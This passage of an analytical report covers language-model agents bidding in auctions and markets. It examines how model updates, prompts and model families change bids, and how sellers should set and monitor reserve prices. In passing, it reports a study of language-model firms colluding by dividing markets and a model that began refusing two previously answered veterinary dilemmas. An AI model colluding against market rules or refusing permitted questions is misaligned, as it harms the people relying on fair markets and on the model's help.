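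A logit model can't produce this pattern, because adding a fine can only make breaking the rule less attractive. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that a fine turns a prohibition into a cost-benefit calculation, as happened when a daycare centre fined parents for late pickups and more of them came late. A platform that fitted λ to large fines would therefore mispredict the effect of small ones. The experiment raised the fine and the likelihood of an audit together, so it can't show which restored compliance.

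Penalties that players impose on each other may not work either. When Teo let players in the public goods game punish one another, the Qwen 2.5 models contributed 0.25 to 2.32 fewer tokens in the final round, whereas people contributed about 12 more.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of language-model firms that could collude by dividing up markets. Public rules with enforced sanctions cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written ban in the prompt had no reliable effect. The study tested the rules and sanctions together, so it doesn't show how large a sanction has to be.

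A marketplace could test this on trial sellers by combining two values of c with two kinds of notice, one that only shows the new rating and one that also links the drop in rating to a change in the listing. The platform would have to send the notice itself, because a client that profits from false claims has no reason to add it to its agent's prompt.

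## Do the tuned values survive a model update or a new prompt?

A reserve price fitted to this month's bids suits next month's auctions only if the agents keep bidding the same way. No study has tested a fitted reserve after a model update. Existing studies show only how much agents' behaviour changes, so a seller has to calculate what an outdated reserve would cost.

### Four changes, and which of them the platform can see

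Four changes can alter an agent's bids even though the item is worth the same to its client as before.

| Change | Who makes it | What the platform sees |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The client, or the provider if the client uses a name that always points to the latest version | The public release, but not which clients have switched |
| Changed service behind a fixed snapshot name | The provider, or an intermediary that passes on requests | Nothing, and the client usually sees nothing either |
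| New system prompt | The client | Nothing |
| New task prompt | The platform | The text it sends, but not what the client's software adds |

A platform that hosts the agents chooses the model and can read every prompt, so only the second change stays hidden from it. A platform that only receives bids could ask clients which model snapshot they use, but it could not verify their answers.

A client who updates the program that runs its agent may also change the agent's standing instructions without meaning to, because such programs can add their own text to what the model receives. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, intercepted what developers' command-line programs send to the model along with a question. By default, Anthropic's program added a system prompt of 17,766 characters and descriptions of 30 tools, and OpenAI's Codex added a prompt of 21,335 characters.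 Even at their minimum settings, both programs added text that the user hadn't written.

### Different behaviour under the same name

In the most dramatic reported case, GPT-4o judged answers from an agent running on a DeepSeek model (Liu, 2026, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*). The agent tried 11 styles of answering. GPT-4o compared each answer with a standard one, and the agent then used winning styles more often and losing styles less often. Liu trained the agent on one kind of task and then on another, and measured how much the first round changed the styles it ended up favouring in the second. A coefficient of 0 means that the first round had no effect on those styles.

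In May 2026, eight runs gave an average coefficient of 1.176. In June, eight runs with the same protocol and snapshot name, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, all gave exactly 0. Liu concludes that only a silent update by the provider can plausibly explain the change, but describes it as one case that doesn't establish a general law.

The evidence for a silent update is weak. Both batches reached GPT-4o through an intermediary, and a fault there would explain the results at least as well as a new model would. On 27 June, Liu ran the same snapshot through a different intermediary, and the effect was back at 0.986. If OpenAI had changed the model, the second route should have shown the change too, unless OpenAI had already reversed it. The exact zeros are also suspicious. Liu's random baseline shows that even a judge picking winners at random would have shifted the agent's styles. If no verdicts had arrived,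 the styles would have stayed where they started and every run would have given zero. Liu excluded another GPT-4o result, with zero accuracy, as a data artefact.

Huang provides better evidence, because only part of the behaviour changed. The study asked models to approve or oppose courses of action in moral dilemmas and measured how much their answers depended on the form of the question. Huang compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026 in 768 trials, using the same model name, matching questions and the same route to the model. With reasoning switched off, the effect of option order in the prompt fell by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091 on a scale from −1 to 1. The effect of swapping "approve" for "oppose" was −0.273 both times. This comparison used only 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons also found that the order effect fell, by 41% to 48%.

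The amount of reasoning also changed. When Huang requested low effort in June, the model wrote an average of 279 characters of reasoning, and it reasoned 59% of the time. In August it wrote none at low effort, and at the maximum setting it wrote about 80% as much as in June. The model also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care that it had answered before.

In documentation quoted by Huang, Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. It may still change the surrounding service, such as request routing, safety classifiers and sampling, and describes the effects as minor. Huang can't tell which of these was responsible.

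A model whose name stays the same can also keep behaving the same way. When Huang repeated identical prompts after four weeks, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two weeks. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated only 85.6% of its answers within two weeks, but the changes roughly cancelled out, leaving its average position almost unchanged.

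Neither study involved auctions, so the sizes of these effects can't be applied to bids. They do show sellers that a snapshot name doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour, and that one measure can shift while another stays the same. The change in reasoning is the most worrying, because models that worked through the rules in the auction experiments mostly bid their values, while older models that wrote short plans underbid. If a service stopped an agent from reasoning without telling the seller, the agent's bids could change a great deal, though no one has tested this with bidders. A log of the requested effort wouldn't show whether the agent had reasoned. Sonnet 5 did no reasoning on 99.1% of Huang's low-effort calls.

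A change in the intermediary also matters to the seller, even if the model stays the same. For example, if a client's requests start to fail and its software fills in a default bid, the seller sees different bids under the same model name.

### Instructions from the client

A client might tell its agent to be careful with money. In a second-price auction with private values, this shouldn't affect the bid. Zhu and colleagues tested this by telling each agent how much it would pay for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. The risk-averse agent would pay $4, the risk-neutral one $5 and the risk-seeking one $6.

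The risk-averse persona moved the average bid across the four older models from $2.67 below value to $4.71 below, while the risk-neutral persona moved it to $1.82 below. Claude 3.5 Haiku bid close to its value without a persona, but an average of $8.40 above value with the risk-seeking persona. In the school-matching experiment, the risk-averse persona raised the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 4.2% to about 19%.

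The evidence for these effects is stronger on some measures than on others. Under the risk-averse persona, the average miss, ignoring direction, rose in all four models. The rise wasn't significant in a stricter test that treats each model as one observation, but a test with only four observations has little statistical power. Zhu and colleagues found no detectable change under the risk-seeking persona, where the average miss across the four models went from $3.20 to $3.49.

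With the persona, Claude's average miss must have been at least $8.40. If each model supplied the same number of bids, the other three missed by less than $2 on average, compared with about $3.60 without the persona. The persona apparently made Claude far worse and the others better, but a seller who looked only at the pooled average would have concluded that it had no effect.

Instructions can also change how strongly agents' bids are correlated. Sheng and Guo tried seven ways of prompting bidders on two models in their advertising market. The correlation between two brands' bids for the same query was 0.78 when agents judged the conversation and 0.06 when they calculated a bid, and many of the calculated bids were close to zero.

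This reversed the ranking of two pricing rules. The rule that uses one brand's bid to estimate what the other would pay had earned more than a constant reserve on the main set of bids, but it earned less on the calculating agents' bids. To find out how much correlation between the brands' bids the rule needs, Sheng and Guo re-paired one brand's bids at random across demand scenarios, which weakened the correlation without changing either brand's own set of bids. They refitted both rules each time and found that the rule reliably outperformed the constant reserve only when the correlation was above about 0.3. They warn that this threshold is specific to their market.

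Sheng and Guo also deliberately added errors to the fitted values, which is similar to keeping an old fit after behaviour has changed. In a market with four brands, 20 cents of noise in the estimated average bids made the correlation-based rule earn less than a constant reserve. But in 28,800 checks, no bidder could gain by misreporting its value, so the errors only reduced the seller's revenue.

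### Instructions from the platform

The platform may want to translate or edit its description of the auction. In a July 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues found that changing the language or currency in the prompt made little difference to how GPT-4 models bid. If that held generally, a seller could make such edits without refitting the tuned values.

Other edits have had much larger effects. Replacing "second-highest bid" with "price to win" led Claude Sonnet 5 to bid about two-thirds of its value, although the rule was the same. Zhu and colleagues found that in the ascending clock auction, Sonnet 5 exited on average $2.12 away from its value under one description and $0.49 away under another. In the bluffing game that Pechon-Elkins and Chun audited, a more formal description made GPT-4o-mini bluff far more often.

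One explanation is that translation keeps the phrases a model uses to recognise the auction format, while the "price to win" wording removed them. Nobody has tested this directly, and the July 2025 result comes from older models. A seller should therefore run trial auctions after any edit to the payment rule, but could reasonably worry less about a change of currency.

A prompt edit that improves agents' bidding can also make a tuned reserve price outdated. When Zhu and colleagues added a statement that the bid determines whether the agent wins, not what it pays, the older models' average bidding error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Explaining what happens if the agent wins or loses cut it to $1.29. Asking agents to consider what the others would bid raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. If a seller set a low reserve because agents underbid, then added an explanation that corrected the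 underbidding, the reserve would be too low.

A behavioural model might be expected to cope better with a new task than a plain average from the old one. Huang ran a test of this kind with Claude Haiku 4.5. A two-parameter logistic model, fitted to twenty dilemmas, predicted two effects of question wording in ten new dilemmas. Huang recorded the predictions before looking at the model's yes-or-no answers:

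| Effect on the answer | Average carried over from old dilemmas | Fitted model's prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer word ("yes" or "no") | −0.404 | −0.441 | −0.489 |
| Printed position | −0.332 | −0.372 | −0.317 |

The fitted model predicted the first effect better than the old average did, but the second effect worse. Its predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39 between predicted and observed effects. This is one model in a setting far from auctions, but it gives a seller no reason to assume that a fitted curve will stay accurate longer than a simple record of past gaps between bid and value.

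### What a stale reserve costs

Take the earlier illustration of a second-price auction with two agents, values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a seller with no use for the item. Suppose that each agent bids a constant share of its value, and let k be the bid factor to which the seller fitted the reserve divided by the agents' current bid factor. The revenue formula from that illustration then gives, for k up to 2,

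share of attainable revenue lost = 0.2 − 0.6k² + 0.4k³

The loss is zero at k = 1, where the fit is still right. At k = 2 it is total, because no bid exceeds the reserve. The table compares a move away from truthful bidding with the reverse move:

| Lower bid factor | Loss if the seller fitted to truthful agents and they fall to this factor | Loss if the seller fitted to this factor and agents become truthful |
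|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 4.4% | 2.1% |
| 0.67 | 20% | 5.2% |
| 0.6 | 39% | 7.0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 10% |

In the fourth row, the seller has tuned the reserve to 0.5 for truthful agents, which then start bidding 0.6 of their value. Neither bid clears the reserve in 69% of auctions, and average revenue is 0.154, compared with 0.250 at a reserve of 0.3. In the reverse case, the seller has tuned the reserve to 0.3 and the agents then become truthful. The seller makes a sale in 91% of auctions and earns 0.387, compared with 0.417 at a reserve of 0.5. Setting the reserve too high loses more revenue because the seller misses whole sales, rather than just getting a lower price in some of them.

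This again favours the lower reserve. If the seller thinks truthful bids and bids of 0.6 of value are equally likely, the reserve that maximises expected revenue is about 0.35, much nearer to 0.3 than to 0.5. That reserve loses 4.2% of attainable revenue if the agents bid truthfully and 2.1% if they bid 0.6 of value.

By this calculation, most of the changes in bidding described above would cost the seller little. The risk-averse persona lowered the average bid from about 0.89 to 0.81 of the average value. If every bid fell by the same proportion, a seller who kept its old reserve would lose 0.7%. If clients replaced GPT-4o with a model that bids truthfully, the seller would lose less than 1%, since GPT-4o's average bid was already about 0.87 of the average value. The exception is the "price to win" wording, which the platform controls. A seller with a reserve of 0.5 would lose 20% if its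 bidders reacted to that wording as Claude Sonnet 5 did.

These figures are based on a constant bid factor. If an update created a group of agents that bid far below value, the average could understate the loss.

The entry fee from the earlier illustration is less fragile. Suppose a platform fits a fee of 0.86 to agents with a precision λ of 20, and an update lowers λ to 4. The best fee would be 0.80, but keeping it at 0.86 loses only about 1% of revenue. If λ instead rises from 4 to 20, keeping the fee at 0.80 loses about 3%. The calculation covers only a change in how noisily agents respond. The loss could be much larger if a new prompt changed what the agents thought entry was worth.

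### Monitoring with test auctions

A seller can check for drift by repeating the same test auctions, in which it assigns the bidders' values, at intervals and comparing the gaps between bid and value across tests. Liu recommends repeating baseline measurements every month.

The number of bids needed depends on the size of the shift that the seller wants to detect. If s is the standard deviation of the gaps and d is the shift in their average, each test needs about

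n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s ÷ d)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size d. With a standard deviation of $5, detecting a shift of $1 takes about 392 bids before the change and 392 after.

That is more precision than a reserve price usually needs. If values average $24.50, a $1 fall in the average bid of previously truthful agents costs about 0.1% of revenue in the two-bidder illustration. A $4 fall costs about 2.6%, and the seller can detect it with about 25 bids in each test. The seller therefore needs few bids to detect a costly change, at least when the whole distribution of bids moves.

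Ordinary auction logs are much less efficient, because the seller can compare only raw bids. In the laboratory design with values up to $49, truthful bids have a standard deviation of about $14, so detecting a $1 shift takes about 3,100 bids before the model or prompt changes and another 3,100 after. Even then, the shift might come from a change in clients' values.

The sample-size formula also assumes independent bids. Zhu and colleagues note that agents often repeat a plan word for word, so the effective sample is closer to the number of different values than to the number of bids. A hundred bids at the same $20 value may add little. The seller should use many different values, in cents if necessary, and reuse the list in every test to remove variation that comes from the values. If an agent's gaps at the same values have a correlation of 0.8 between tests, the seller needs a fifth as many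 bids, or about 78 instead of 392.

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a seller that tests monthly has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Lowering the chance to 1% per test reduces the yearly chance to 11%, but raises the number of bids needed to detect a $1 shift from 392 to about 584.

Average gaps aren't enough, because Huang saw one measure halve while another stayed the same. A seller should also record the share of bids far below value, the correlation between agents' bids, the number of empty or refused responses and, where it has access, the amount of reasoning. The seller should send the tests by the same route each time. Huang compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers through a command-line program with its answers through the provider's direct interface, and most of the apparent difference came from the passage of time.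 For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of answers in a readable format differed by 41 percentage points between the two routes, compared with 0.2 for GPT-5.5, although the dates of collection also differed.

Test auctions on the seller's own agents can reveal a changed model or service, but not a new system prompt written by a client. To detect a new prompt, the platform would have to invite clients' own agents into auctions with assigned values. A client could give its agent different instructions for the tests, and would have a motive to do so if low test bids led to a lower reserve. The platform could weaken that motive by using the tests only to detect changes and setting each client's reserve from other clients' bids.

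When an alarm goes off, the seller also has to decide what to do with its old data. Huang advises repeating part of an earlier collection before combining it with a new one, and reporting any difference. If the repeated bids clearly differ from the old ones, the seller should refit on new bids alone. In the meantime, it can use a lower compromise reserve, since failing to notice underbidding is the more expensive mistake.

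## Does tuning on one model family carry over to others?

A reserve price can be wrong from the start if the seller fitted it to agents unlike the ones that bid. Suppose a seller runs a thousand trial auctions with GPT-4o agents, finds that they underbid and lowers the reserve. If most clients send Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, which on average bid close to their value, the seller gives up revenue to allow for underbidding that isn't typical of these agents.

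Statisticians call this overfitting, which means matching features of a sample that the wider population doesn't share. More data usually helps, but here it has to come from other models. Data from another thousand GPT-4o auctions would make estimates of GPT-4o's errors more precise but provide no information about Claude's. Monthly test auctions wouldn't expose the problem either, because GPT-4o may keep bidding as before.

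If a platform tests its description of the rules on only one model family, it could easily overfit in the same way and adopt wording that harms another. When Zhu and colleagues asked bidders to consider the worst case for each bid, the average error across their four older models fell only from $3.24 to $3.07, because Claude and Gemma improved while Gemini and GPT-4o got worse. Describing the sealed auction as a rising clock helped Gemma a lot but made Gemini much worse. In the school-matching experiment, a prompt to think one rejection ahead raised Gemma's share of wrongly ordered pairs from 2.6% to 12.7% and GPT-4o's from 1.0% to 4.8%, with little effect on the other two.

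### Traders in a double auction

Newer models also differ from one another. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, tested three of them in a double auction, where buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. They copied a 1962 experiment by Vernon Smith, which showed that human traders soon settle near the price at which supply equals demand.

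Each market had 11 buyers, each with a private maximum price between $0.75 and $3.25, and 11 sellers, each with a private minimum price in the same range. Supply and demand met at $2.00 with six trades a round, but no trader had this information. In each of five rounds, software picked one trader at a time at random, up to 300 times. The chosen trader could improve on the best offer from its own side or accept the best offer from the other side. All traders in a market ran on the same model, and there were ten markets per model.

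| Traders | Trades, round 1 | Trades, round 5 | Average price, round 5 | Price dispersion, round 1 | Price dispersion, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.4 | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7% | 28.1% |
| People (Smith) | 5 | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8% | 3.5% |

Price dispersion is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. None of the three models fully converged, and only GPT-5.4 mini's prices moved steadily closer to $2.00. In the last round, its traders realised 91% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 72% for Gemini and 67% for GPT-5.4.

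Most of the difference comes from when traders accept an offer. GPT-5.4 traders usually improved their offers by one cent at a time and waited until the gap between the best bid and the best asking price had almost closed. Gemini traders accepted offers across a gap of about $0.50 on average. With 22 traders and 300 turns, a trader that hasn't yet traded gets roughly 14 turns a round, so traders moving one cent at a time often run out of turns. Struski and colleagues accept that longer rounds might have produced more trades, but point out that a slow market still wastes gains in the meantime.

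Suppose a platform charges a fixed fee per trade and uses the trading volume of GPT-5.4 mini to forecast its income. GPT-5.4 mini traders made about 29 trades over the five rounds, while GPT-5.4 traders made about 15. If the platform's traders ran on GPT-5.4, it would collect about half of what it expected, even if the fee didn't affect how often they traded.

These two models come from the same developer, and their trade counts differ more from each other than either does from Gemini's 21. The study covers only two developers, one of them with a single model, so it can't separate the effect of the model family from the effect of the individual model.

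Behaviour also depended on the trader's role. Supply and demand were mirror images, so traders had no strategic reason to behave differently as buyers than as sellers. Yet GPT-5.4 mini's sellers made more than 90% of their price improvements in one-cent steps, while nearly 40% of its buyers' improvements exceeded 25 cents. Its sellers also posted about three times as many orders as its buyers. A minimum price step chosen from the buyers' behaviour might therefore suit the sellers badly.

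*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found an even wider gap within one family when it ran two Llama models through the same strategy-proof mechanism 30 times each. The winning bid equalled the bidder's value in all 30 runs with Llama 4 Scout but in only one run with Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1's bids averaged only 0.93 below its value of 90, but they ranged from 75 to 100. Scout's bid was 90 every time, so its 30 runs amount to one observation at one value.

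### How much a thousand bids are worth

Suppose a seller has 1,000 bids, 250 from each of four families, and wants to predict how a fifth will bid. Bids from one family share that family's habits, so the 250th adds much less than the first. The loss of information depends on ρ, the correlation between errors from the same family, which equals the share of the total variance that comes from differences between families. With n bids in equal groups of m,

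effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the correction to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 249 × 0.1 = 25.9, so the 1,000 bids give as much information as about 39 independent ones. If individual errors have a standard deviation of $5, the uncertainty in the average shortfall is about $0.80, rather than the $0.16 the seller would calculate by treating all 1,000 bids as independent.

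Collecting more bids from the same families hardly helps. With 10,000 bids the effective sample size is still just under 40, and it cannot exceed 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 however many bids are collected. Spreading the original 1,000 bids over 20 families would raise the effective sample size to about 169.

A correlation of 0.1 may be too low. In second-price auctions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's average bid was 0.98 of the average value, compared with 0.93 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for Gemma 3 27B. If errors within each model have a standard deviation of $5, those averages imply a correlation of about 0.15 and an effective sample size of 26.

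The small effective sample matters when clients may bring models that the seller hasn't tried. If the four families make up the whole market in known proportions, the seller has 250 bids from each group it will meet, and the only remaining problem is repetition within each family.

The right correlation also depends on what the seller wants to estimate. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that the precision of a cutoff depends on whether observations from the same group tend to fall on the same side of it. In one document collection, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations at the median and 621 at the 95th percentile. A reserve is also a cutoff. If values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and each model bids a constant share of its value, a reserve of 0.44 blocks 45% of Claude's bids and 56% of Gemma's. Whether a bid clears depends mostly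 on the value, so ρ for clearing the reserve is only about 0.01 and the 1,000 bids are equivalent to about 290 independent ones. The seller therefore knows more about how many bids will clear than about how far an untested family underbids. But Noonan's formula is for large numbers of groups, so it is only a rough guide with four groups.

Errors aren't fully independent across model families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models, pairs from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, and pairs with the same architecture 7.6 points more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports confident errors shared by GPT-4.1 and Claude models, but one of its comparisons is based on only 12 questions that both models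 missed and isn't statistically significant.

Those studies used exam questions and similar tasks, so their figures can't replace ρ in the formula. A seller could adapt a measure from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). The measure is the share of answer pairs with at least one error in which both models gave the same wrong answer. For bids, the seller could take all pairs in which at least one agent's bid is off from its value by more than a dollar, and count how often the other agent's bid is off by a similar amount in the same direction.

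The auction evidence on near-duplicate models covers only what winning is worth to them. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) simulated auctions in which 110 models compete to answer user prompts. A model's value for a prompt was its estimated chance of answering correctly minus a cost based on its size. On average, the prompt alone explained 67% of the variation in a model's value, and adding a rival's value explained only 5 percentage points more. The pairs with the most dependence left after accounting for the prompt were near-duplicates, whose values were almost perfectly correlated. A seller estimating how values vary should therefore count an agent and its near-duplicate as little more than one bidder. Software computed the bids for the models, so the study contains no evidence that near-duplicates make the same bidding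 mistakes.

### One reserve for different kinds of bidder

In the earlier second-price illustration, two agents have evenly spread values. If both bid truthfully in half of the auctions and both bid 0.6 of their value in the other half, the best separate reserves are 0.5 and 0.3, respectively. The "price to win" wording produced a gap nearly this wide between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

For bid factors a, the best common reserve r is

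r = ½ × (average of 1/a) ÷ (average of 1/a²)

where the averages run over auctions, provided that r is below the smallest bid factor. Here it is ½ × 1.333 ÷ 1.889, or about 0.353. That is the same compromise as for a seller unsure which kind of bidder it faces, and other aims give different ones:

| Aim | Reserve | Loss with truthful bidders | Loss with bids of 0.6 × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest revenue, equal shares | 0.353 | 4.2% | 2.1% |
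| Highest revenue, 80% truthful | 0.418 | 1.4% | 11.7% |
| Smallest worst loss | 0.367 | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The losses are measured against the separate optimum for each group. Weighting by market share earns the most if the shares are right. The shares should come from the seller's own auctions, because a model's popularity elsewhere is a poor predictor of who bids on used servers, and the number of trial bids from each family doesn't predict this at all. A seller that can't estimate the shares can minimise the worst loss, which requires only a list of the behaviours it might face.

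The best reserve also depends on whether agents from different families bid in the same auction. If every auction has one truthful agent and one that bids 0.6 of its value, the best common reserve is 0.40, because the second agent's low bids often leave the winner paying little. A reserve of 0.353 would lose 0.9% of expected revenue in these auctions.

In first-price auctions, the mix of bidders can change how much they bid. Trivedi and colleagues compared groups of four models in which the best model's value averaged about 0.55. The winner bid 12% below its value when the four were similar, but 29% below when one strong model faced three weak ones. These are equilibrium bids, so even a perfect bidder's ratio of bid to value would change with its rivals. The sealed-bid experiments put three copies of the same model in each auction, so their first-price results may not hold when different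 models compete.

### Leaving one family out

A seller can use data it already has to estimate how much revenue it would lose when bidders come from an unfamiliar model family. It sets aside every bid from one family, chooses the reserve using the rest, and measures revenue on the bids it set aside. It then repeats this for each family. Splitting the bids at random wouldn't work, because every family would appear on both sides of the split and the test would overstate how well the reserve would perform on an unfamiliar family.

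As an illustration, suppose each of the four older models always bids the share of its value given above:

| Family left out | Reserve fitted to the other three | Loss on the family left out | Loss with the textbook reserve of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.425 | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| Gemini | 0.431 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.440 | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 0.461 | 2.2% | 5.7% |

Tuning on other families helps a lot with Gemma and GPT-4o, makes little difference with Gemini and slightly hurts with Claude. A reserve fitted to all four older models would lose 0.8% if the newcomers were truthful, as the newest models mostly are under standard wording.

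The seller can also choose the reserve that minimizes the worst-case loss over a range of bid factors. For any factor between 0.78 and 1, a reserve of 0.436 loses at most 0.9% of revenue. That limit doesn't hold outside the range, and the loss would rise to 6.9% if bidders bid two-thirds of their value. Replaying the logged bids is again safer than relying on averages.

Even a consistent result across four families is weak evidence. Suppose a new prompt reduces bidding errors in all four. If the prompt had no real effect, all four would still move in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Reducing that chance to below one in twenty takes six families, assuming their errors are unrelated.

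No published study has set a reserve price using some model families and then tested it on a family left out. The nearest test for language-model bidders is Khaleti's *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), which gave six small open reasoning models the estimated chance of winning at each possible bid and compared their results with an exact calculator's. With a tight limit on reasoning, the models recovered 42% to 85% of the calculator's advantage over a model that did no reasoning. Software that checked each bid against the model's own figures, and replaced inconsistent bids with the calculator's, raised this to between 84% and 100%. Khaleti chose the software's settings on some eBay auctions and scored them on others, and the same settings also worked in a simulated advertising market. All of these tests used the same six models, so they don't show whether the settings would carry over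 to new ones.

### A separate reserve for each family

If the seller knew which family each agent belonged to, it could set a separate reserve for each family. When agents bid truthfully in half of the auctions and bid 0.6 of their value in the other half, separate reserves earn 3.5% more than the common reserve of 0.353. With the four older models' bid factors, separate reserves would add only about 0.4%, which may be less than the seller would lose by estimating four reserves from smaller samples.

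The seller would also have to identify the bidder's model family. The written plans that Zhu and colleagues collected differ recognisably by family. Gemini stated an intention to bid below value in 88% of its plans and discussed its opponents in 5%, while the figures for Gemma were 4% and 73%. But a seller normally receives a bid without a plan, and a client could rewrite any text that its agent has to submit.

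Clients could profit by disguising their agents. If two truthful agents pass as members of the low-bidding family, their reserve falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and each client's average profit rises from 0.083 to 0.131. If the platform accepts whatever model name a client declares, clients can lie without penalty. The platform could treat any bid above 0.6 as proof of a false label, but then an agent's bid would affect its future reserve, and bidding truthfully could reduce its later profits. Certification by the model's provider would avoid that problem, though a client could still have the certified model submit a bid calculated by another program.

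Whether unequal reserves are acceptable depends partly on what should be equal. Under separate reserves, two clients who value the server equally can pay different prices because they chose different software. The client with the more accurate agent pays more, which penalises clients for using better agents.

A common reserve also treats clients unequally. If the reserve is 0.353, a client with a truthful agent can buy with a value of 0.353, but a client whose agent bids 0.6 of its value needs a value of at least 0.588. Separate reserves of 0.5 for the truthful agent and 0.3 for the other would let both clients buy at a value of 0.5. A platform could defend separate reserves on that ground, but only if it labelled agents reliably. If it wrongly placed the second client's agent in the truthful family, that client would need a value of 0.83 to clear the reserve.

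## When is a rule that needs no model of behaviour the better choice?

Tuning a reserve price to agents' mistakes does not correct them. In the two-agent illustration, the agents bid 0.88 of their value, as GPT-4o did on average. Adjusting the reserve to these bids is worth only 1.2% to the seller, while getting the agents to bid their full value would be worth 15%. A seller should therefore first ask whether it can prevent the mistakes.

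### Making the right choice obvious

One way is to ask agents an easier question. Zhu and colleagues used obvious strategy-proofness as their guide, a concept the economist Shengwu Li introduced in 2017. A mechanism has this property if, at any point where an agent could first depart from honest play, the worst outcome from continuing honestly is at least as good as the best outcome from departing.

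The ascending clock meets this condition when values are private. Suppose an agent values the server at $60 and the clock shows $45. If the agent leaves now, it earns nothing, which is also the worst it can do by staying and planning to leave at $60. It can therefore see that staying is the safe choice without thinking about its rivals.

A sealed second-price auction is strategy-proof but fails this stricter test. An agent that values the item at $60 may earn nothing by bidding honestly, while a bid of $45 could earn it almost $60 if the rivals bid close to zero. To see that the honest bid is better, the agent has to compare the two bids separately for each possible rival bid.

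In the experiments, the clock rose in steps of $0.50, and agents weren't told when their rivals left. The average gap between bid and value changed as follows:

| Model | Sealed second-price auction | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

Most of the misses of $10 to $20 also disappeared.

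The comparison may slightly overstate the clock's advantage. A clock auction ends when the second-last bidder leaves, so there is no record of where the winner would have stopped. In this design, the two losing bidders have an average value of about $18.40, compared with $24.50 for all three. If the clock averages cover only the losers' exits, an agent that always underbid by the same percentage would appear to cut its average shortfall by a quarter. Gemini's shortfall fell by the same proportion, so its average bidding may not have improved. The shortfalls of GPT-4o and Gemma fell by far too much to be explained this way.

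It isn't clear which feature of the clock auction helps. Claude's exits missed its value by $0.27 when its plan included the rule of staying in while the price is below its value, and by $0.43 when it didn't. Both misses are much smaller than its typical miss of about $2 in the sealed auction, so Claude didn't need to state the rule to follow it.

### What the clock costs

In a clock auction with values up to $49 and steps of $0.50, three honest agents make about 120 decisions instead of submitting three bids. Each decision is another chance for a model call to fail, and GPT-5-mini never completed the procedure in Shah and colleagues' clock auctions. Larger steps would reduce the number of decisions but make the final price less precise.

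A clock auction also gives the seller less data. Tang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information*, point out that the winner of an ascending auction never reveals the most it would have paid, and that sellers often fail to record where the losers dropped out. A seller who wants to replay old auctions at a higher reserve needs to know the winner's maximum to tell whether the item would still have sold.

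Some mechanisms have no obviously strategy-proof version. Deferred acceptance has one only if the schools' priorities satisfy a special condition, which Zhu and colleagues built into their matching market. They then asked students one at a time whether a particular school was their favourite among those remaining. Gemini and GPT-4o made no errors in 179 and 188 decisions, Gemma made 3 in 210, and Claude made 16 in 194. The earlier results for complete rankings counted wrongly ordered pairs of schools rather than wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the new format helped.

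### Telling agents why honesty is safe

A platform that can't change the format can still explain it to the agents. In the school market, Zhu and colleagues told agents that "rejections only redirect, never eliminate", and that a ranking affects the order in which schools consider a student, not whether they do. The average share of wrongly ordered pairs across the four older models fell from 4.2% to 0.2%. A longer prompt that traced what happens after each acceptance or rejection reduced the share only to 1.7%.

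Asking agents to think harder about the game made their rankings worse overall. The error rate rose to 7.8% when the prompt asked them to think one rejection ahead and to 5.1% when it asked them to think two ahead. It was also 5.1% when they had to predict the other students' rankings, and 9.1% when they had to consider what the others expected of them. Zhu and colleagues suspect that these prompts encourage agents to look for a clever strategy where none exists.

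One belief prompt had the opposite effect in the auctions. When models were told that all bidders were rational and asked which strategy those bidders would all settle on, the average bidding error fell from $3.16 to $2.13, although the improvement wasn't significant in the stricter test that counts each model once. The prompt may have helped because it suggests that there is a single right answer.

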